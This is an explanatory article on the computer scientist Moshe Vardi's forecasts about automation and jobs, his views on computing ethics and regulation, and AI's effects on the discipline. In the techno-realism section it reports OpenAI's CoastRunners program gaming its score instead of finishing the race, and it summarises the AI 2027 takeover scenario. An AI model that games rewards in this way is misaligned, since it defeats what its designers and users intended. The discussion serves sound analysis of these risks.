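Vardi answered the historical argument with an imagined conversation between two horses in the early 1900s. One worries about the motor car, and the other replies that technology has always created new jobs for horses and always will. The number of working horses peaked in 1915. The story shows that a long trend can end, but horses, unlike people, were never customers or voters and could not retrain. Vardi did not claim to have proved that the trend would end for people. "My own bet is on disruption", he wrote in the 2015 column, after setting out Autor's case.

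### The forecasts in late 2026

Some of Vardi's forecasts have now fallen due.

| Forecast | Made in | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Machines are unlikely to displace much human labour | 2015 | 2025 |
| Driverless cars arrive, eventually eliminating about 10 million US jobs | 2016 | About 2026 for the cars, no date for the jobs |
| Machines can do a very significant fraction of human work | 2012 | 2045 |
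| Human driving is quaint, perhaps illegal | 2015 | 2045 |
| Machines can do almost any job, and half of adults may be out of work | 2016 | 2046 |

The cautious forecast from 2015 was right. When its ten years ran out, US unemployment was about 4%.

Driverless cars did arrive within the decade, but on a small scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. At the end of 2025 it had about 2,500 cars. Even a fleet ten times as large would be tiny compared with the 4 million professional drivers Vardi counted in 2016. Transportation and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), but that figure covers only one month and includes warehouse staff.

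Vardi conceded this point in an interview with Blizovsky (2026) on 4 October 2026 for the Israeli science site Hayadan. He said he had expected drivers to be among the first to lose their jobs and mathematicians among the last. Instead, driving was changing more slowly than he had expected, and young researchers in mathematical and theoretical fields were already asking what would be left for them to do.

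They had more reason to ask by the end of November. Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. OpenAI also released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. That result, which Andreas Maier explained that month in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, is close to Vardi's field.

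Autor made the same mistake as Vardi in expecting highly skilled work to be the safest. One likely reason they were wrong is that a failed proof does very little harm. A program can try thousands of proofs and discard the bad ones, whereas a car that misjudges a left turn may kill someone. The proofs show what AI can do, but they are not evidence that mathematicians are losing their jobs, and Vardi did not say that the profession would disappear. He tells doctoral students who ask for advice to be flexible and agile, because he does not know what the next decade will bring either.

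The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, as Axios reported in November 2026 in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023. The cause was a lack of hiring, not layoffs, and the researchers named AI only as a possible explanation. The finding fits Vardi's concern about office jobs, but many white-collar workers are professionals, whose jobs he expected to grow. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so total employment rose. These totals don't show whether the new jobs pay as well, and Vardi's complaint in 2016 was about a shortage of well-paying jobs.

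Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, wrote that it fell for the wrong reason, because people were leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Vardi had described this problem with the official rate. But the measure he preferred, labour force participation among everyone aged 16 and over, has not changed much either. It was about 63% when he gave his 2016 talk and is now 61.8%. An ageing population would lower participation even if automation had replaced no workers.

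It is too early to judge the forecasts for the 2040s. The 2012 forecast about what machines can do looks much stronger now that they can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The possibility that half of adults will be out of work is harder to assess, partly because many adults already have no job. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives the share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job as 59.3%. About 41% are therefore without one, most of them because they are retired, studying or caring for someone. If the share without a job reaches 50% by 2046, economists will still have to work out how much of the rise came from machines and how much from retirement.

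## Arguments about ethics, regulation and the risks of AI

In January 2019, the month Rice announced his initiative on technology and society, Vardi denied that computing had an ethics crisis. Six years later he wrote that he had been wrong. He supported regulation throughout, but he changed his mind about how much to expect of the people who work for technology companies.

### Cars and the case for regulation

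Talk of an ethical crisis in computing followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. The firm had collected personal data from millions of Facebook profiles without the users' consent and used it for political purposes. Newspapers blamed a lack of ethics, and universities hurried to add ethics courses. Vardi was already teaching one, but in *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?* he doubted that a lack of ethics was the problem and that ethics courses would solve it.

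Vardi compared computing with the car. Crashes kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but in the United States, deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 24 in 1921 to just over one in 2019. He attributed the drop to safer cars and roads, driver licensing and drunk-driving laws, and said that ethics training for drivers had played no part.

He applied the same reasoning to what the social scientist Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism, in which companies earn money by collecting data on people's behaviour and using it to predict or influence them. Because internet users expect free services, companies sell targeted advertising, which requires personal data. Vardi thought it unreasonable to expect a company to give up a business that is very profitable and, in many countries, legal because of ethical qualms. In his view, a society that objects should pass a law,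 just as people oppose the trade in human organs for ethical reasons but rely on the law to enforce the ban.

The industry usually replies that regulation stifles innovation. Vardi agreed, and wrote that "the whole point of regulation is to chill certain kinds of innovation". He added that regulation encourages other kinds, such as more fuel-efficient cars, and admitted that clumsy rules can do unpredictable damage.

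One weakness of the comparison is that drivers correspond most closely to the people who use social media, while a technology company's employees are more like the engineers who design cars. An engineer who knows that a fuel tank may catch fire must decide what to do before any regulator hears about it. Drunk-driving laws are also an awkward example, because the bereaved American parents who campaigned for stricter ones in the 1980s did so partly by persuading the public that drunk driving was shameful and not just unlucky.

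### Legal but unethical

In 2019, Vardi called criticism of technology companies' "unethical" business models misguided. By March 2022, in *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, he considered surveillance capitalism legal, enormously profitable and unethical, although he did not acknowledge that he had changed his mind until much later. He applied the ACM's Code of Ethics, which says that computing professionals should consistently support the public good, and thought it would be extremely difficult to argue that surveillance capitalism does so.

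His complaint was partly about the ACM itself. The association had begun requiring award nominators to attest that, as far as they knew, their candidate had not violated the code. Vardi asked how this applied to the executives and technical leaders of surveillance-capitalism companies. Google supports the $1 million prize that goes with the Turing Award, the ACM's highest honour. The only exception he had seen to the silence was the decision by the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency to suspend Google's sponsorship in 2021, after Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leading researchers on the company's AI ethics team, had lost their jobs. Vardi called for "difficult and nuanced conversations" but did not propose that the ACM refuse Google's money or bar executives from its awards.

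He also cited Cambridge Analytica as evidence that internet companies influence people without their noticing. The scandal established that the firm had wrongly taken people's data without their consent, but not that its advertisements changed many votes.

The January 2024 column, *Computing, You Have Blood on Your Hands!*, was about violence and suicide. Its first case was the 2017 massacre of Rohingya people, a Muslim minority in Myanmar, by the army and armed locals. In 2022 Amnesty International accused Meta, Facebook's parent company, of having "substantially contributed" to human rights violations against the Rohingya, alleging that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred of them and that the company had ignored pleas to curb it. Vardi's second case was the mental health of American children. The suicide rate among those aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017, and Vardi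 asked whether it was a coincidence that Apple released the iPhone in June 2007 and Facebook released its iPhone app a year later.

The Myanmar case is much stronger than the one based on suicide figures. Facebook accepted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence there. The suicide figures mainly show that two things happened during the same years, and few ten-year-olds owned an iPhone in 2008. Vardi acknowledged that several factors may have contributed. He also quoted a line from an internal Facebook document: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The company said this figure covered only girls who already reported such issues. Even so, the document supports Vardi's narrower point that Facebook knew about harm to some of its users.

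He traced these harms to computing's obsession with efficiency. Designers tried to remove every obstacle to sharing, companies moved fast and broke things, and a handful of them came to dominate the industry. He wanted "all computing professionals to accept responsibility" for the result. That includes a programmer who maintains hospital records and had no part in Facebook's decisions about Myanmar. In *How To Be An Ethical Technologist*, a paper for a 2023 talk, Vardi explained that he included the whole profession because technology companies build on academic research and hire graduates whom academics have taught. Professors therefore bear some responsibility, but surely much less than the people who ran Facebook.

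### Is it ethical to work for Big Tech?

Many of Vardi's undergraduates hope to work in Silicon Valley. In 2023 he told *Communications of the ACM* that their starting salaries there were probably higher than an assistant professor's, and that it was "not so simple" to want nothing to do with Silicon Valley. In *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*, in the magazine's January 2025 issue, he asked whether it was ethical to work for Big Tech.

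Vardi started from the public good, the standard in the ACM code. People may also look after themselves, and he quoted the Talmud on the need to balance the two. The profit motive can serve the public, as Adam Smith argued, but no theory guarantees that it always will. Vardi gave climate change as an example of market failure. Most people would agree that it is unethical to work for a tobacco company, but he wrote that "It depends" is the only reasonable answer to whether it is unethical to work for a large technology company.

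His example was Uber under Travis Kalanick, its former chief executive. *Wired* reported that Kalanick used investors' money to subsidise rides, skirted regulations, dismissed safety problems and ran a workplace full of sexual harassment. Vardi was sure that many employees did not know about the misconduct, but that many others did and kept working there. The public learned much more in 2022, when a whistleblower leaked over 124,000 company files to the *Guardian*.

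Vardi did not say what the answer depends on, although the Uber example suggests that what an employee knows matters. Suppose a programmer at Uber works on the software that pays drivers, and she knows that the company is breaking taxi laws in some cities. Passengers enjoy the cheap rides, but taxi drivers are losing income. Her own code only pays people on time. Under the public-good test, she should consider all this, but the test gives her no way to weigh it. It also doesn't settle whether she should resign, object internally or go to a newspaper, or whether resigning would achieve anything if Uber can replace her in a month. *How To Be An Ethical Technologist* is no more specific, and its conclusion repeats the opening of the ACM code.

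The column is more persuasive as a demand that employees at least ask the question. Vardi believed that most do not, and he quoted Upton Sinclair on how hard it is to make a man understand something when his salary depends on not understanding it. He offered no survey to support this. His own columns mention several people who did ask, among them Gebru, the Uber whistleblower and Frances Haugen, who released Facebook's internal documents in 2021. What happened to Gebru suggests that employees who stayed silent may instead have asked themselves hard questions and decided that they were too risky to raise at work.

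Students in Vardi's ethics course at Rice consider the question before they have a salary to lose. He finds some of their essays very moving, and said in the 2023 interview that some of the students seem almost to say, "I was blind, and now I can see." But the students are writing for the people who teach the course, so the essays are weak evidence of what they will do at work.

### Personal duty and the law

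In 2025 Vardi still thought he had been right to call for laws. He had explained in the 2023 talk how the two positions fit together. Profit drives corporations and people build machines, he argued, so it makes sense to expect ethical behaviour from people but not from corporations or machines.

Laws and individual ethics can reinforce each other. Regulators often depend on insiders to find out what a company is doing. Haugen gave her documents to Congress as well as to news organisations, and dozens of states later sued Meta over its effects on young people. A law also lets a conscientious employee refuse an illegal instruction with more confidence, and her employer loses less by behaving well if its competitors have to follow the same rule.

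Another good reason to want both ethics and regulation, which Vardi did not give when he changed his mind, is that laws alone will not achieve much if companies can keep them from passing. He had written in 2019 that the industry had successfully lobbied against regulation for decades.

### Techno-realism

In *Techno-Optimism, Techno-Pessimism, and Techno-Realism* (January 2026), Vardi called his position techno-realism and placed it between those of two well-known documents about AI. The optimistic one is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who credits technology and free markets with most human progress and believes that slowing AI down would cause deaths. Andreessen lists "tech ethics" among the ideas that he says have demoralised society.

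The pessimistic account is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI companies automate their own research and soon have systems far more capable than people. In one ending, the AI wipes out humanity. In the other, developers slow down in time to keep control, but a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

Techno-realism is the view that AI can serve the common good only if the incentives of the companies building it change. Vardi illustrated the problem with an experiment that OpenAI described in 2016. Its researchers had trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race, but they rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and circled there to hit them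 repeatedly. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats. The program scored about 20% more than human players on average without finishing the race.

OpenAI presented this as a warning about how engineers set goals for AI, and Vardi turned it into a criticism of the profit motive. In his version, the company is the boat and profit is the score. If a social media company earns more when people stay online longer, and angry people stay longer, it can increase its profit by making people angry.

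Moral appeals could not have changed the boat's behavior, so the researchers had to change what they rewarded. Governments can similarly change companies' incentives with taxes, fines and liability for harm, which connects the example to Vardi's 2019 argument. Profit is usually a better measure than the boat's score, because a company normally has to sell something that people want. But companies, unlike the boat, can lobby the people who set the rules, which makes Vardi's problem harder to solve than OpenAI's.

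Vardi and Andreessen disagree directly about markets. Vardi's view is closer to that of *AI 2027* than the word "pessimism" suggests, because the developers in that scenario take risks largely to stay ahead of their rivals. Kokotajlo and colleagues also worry about incentives, but they expect a much greater disaster to result.

Vardi also criticised *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, an article by Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and David Patterson, who had helped recruit Vardi to the magazine. They reject both a laissez-faire attitude and overregulation. They accept that commercial interests usually guide new technology in a market economy, but they think practical AI is still young enough for the people who build it to steer it by deliberately working for the common good. They propose 18 milestones for research and advise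 developers to concentrate on fields where higher productivity would increase employment.

In Vardi's view, none of this will be enough while the companies' incentives stay the same. A university laboratory can work towards a milestone without waiting for Congress to act, as Cuéllar and colleagues could reply, but a few companies build the most capable systems and decide how to use them. At those companies, the plan depends on employees putting the common good ahead of their employer's priorities, which is close to what Vardi had asked of Big Tech workers a year earlier.

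### "What if we succeed?"

Vardi has written more about what companies do with AI now than about whether people could lose control of it. In the 2022 column on the ACM, he wrote that computing's biggest problem was powerful corporations using AI to support an arguably unethical business model. He considered machine bias a serious but lesser problem.

Vardi thinks AI researchers should have considered what happens if they reach their goal. In a 2023 interview with Communications of the ACM, he repeated a question from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, "What if we succeed?" Vardi found it amazing how few people had asked what would follow if researchers built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. He complained that Alan Turing did not consider the implications at all in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. Turing did consider them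 a year later, in a lecture where he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

In the same interview Vardi cited the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's phrase "Turing Trap" as a warning that machines built to imitate people may reproduce human faults. Brynjolfsson's main argument was that machines that replace workers, instead of helping them do more, reduce those workers' bargaining power. This was closer to Vardi's own concerns about work.

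Vardi wanted computing to learn from the Amish, who in his account decide whether to adopt a technology by asking how it will affect the way they want to live. They value close communities, so they do without cars, which would take people too far away. They accept mobile phones because talking to one another is good, but not smartphones or social media. Vardi was not sure that the rest of society could work this way. Amish elders can watch what a phone does to a village, but nobody knew what would happen when two and a half billion people could share things on Facebook until they were doing it. After one of his talks on automation and jobs, an audience member advised him to stop giving such talks because they would be bad for funding.

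In 2015 Vardi signed an open letter on AI safety, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories called for research to ensure that increasingly capable systems do what people want, and listed formal methods, Vardi's speciality, among the relevant fields. Over 8,000 people have signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind as well as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone. Vardi's signature suggests that he considered the research important and timely, but it is weak evidence of how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

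### The bubble and the data centres

When Blizovsky interviewed him in October 2026, Vardi feared that investment in AI had become a bubble and that its collapse could do serious economic damage. In his view, companies were spending huge sums without a business model that clearly justified them. He stressed that he was no expert on business and was relying partly on the financial press.

Vardi still expected AI to change the world far more than the internet had. He reconciled the two views with Amara's law, the observation that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Many internet companies failed when the dot-com bubble burst, but the internet later transformed commerce and communication. This example shows that a bubble and a technological revolution can happen together, but not that AI is in a bubble now.

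Vardi also said that US residents who oppose data centres in or near their towns come from more than one political camp. The companies promise them broad benefits in the future, but are building the data centres nearby now. He wanted developers to put more effort into models that use less energy and cost less to build.

Vardi also objected to companies that promise to benefit humanity without naming the problems they intend to solve. He said he would vote "with twenty fingers" for using AI to cure cancer, if the expense and environmental impact were reasonable. Techno-realism leads to the same complaint, because companies choose projects by what they will earn, and a society might choose different ones.

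### A discipline in crisis

Vardi has also used the word "crisis" about computing as a discipline, though what he means by it has changed from year to year. In *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?* (2024), he discussed the risks of AI since the arrival of ChatGPT and computing professionals' responsibility for them. He complained that little research on the subject appeared at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, and wanted a professional society to convene a field-wide discussion of AI's future.

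By November 2025 the crisis was also financial. In *Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis* (2025), Vardi contrasted the tens of billions of dollars Silicon Valley was spending in pursuit of general AI with the shortage of funds for academic research. Federal support was shrinking, fewer international students were coming, and computing graduates had worse job prospects. He had earlier asked the technology companies for help in a column that Communications of the ACM lists as "Big Tech, You Need Academia. Speak Up!" In the title he appeals to their interests rather than their conscience, which is consistent with his view of what motivates corporations.

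Vardi's column "Whither Computing?" (Communications of the ACM, July 2026) began by describing a meeting with 20 doctoral students who wondered whether they had chosen the wrong subject. They expected fewer undergraduates to enrol, which would mean fewer teaching posts. Vardi remembered similar worries after the dot-com crash, when his task force on offshoring had been optimistic about the profession, an optimism that proved justified over the next 20 years. This time he did not expect a simple recovery. Senior developers told him that AI coding tools made them much more productive, but companies were hiring fewer beginners, and he asked how anyone would become a senior developer without first being a junior one. Coding, the most basic skill computer science departments teach, might no longer be worth much.

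The students were also uneasy about joining an industry that many people had come to see as evil. Vardi called this change in reputation "envillainization". He asked the ACM's incoming leaders to organise a deep conversation, modelled on the offshoring task force, about what it now means to advance computing as a science and a profession.

The ACM may not be able to lead that conversation. In the same issue James Larus, the magazine's editor-in-chief, argued that the ACM had become more a publisher than a professional society. Members' dues brought in only $1.4 million of its $25.2 million revenue in 2024, while its digital library brought in 77%. Larus had not noticed the ACM's name in the recent debates about AI. *Wither/Whither the ACM* (2026), a response to both columns on the blog Computational Complexity, agreed that the ACM had not been a true professional society for a long time.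 The ACM shares the field with several other organisations, and the Computing Research Association takes the lead on research. Vardi's best evidence that the ACM can do this sort of work is the offshoring report, which is now 20 years old.
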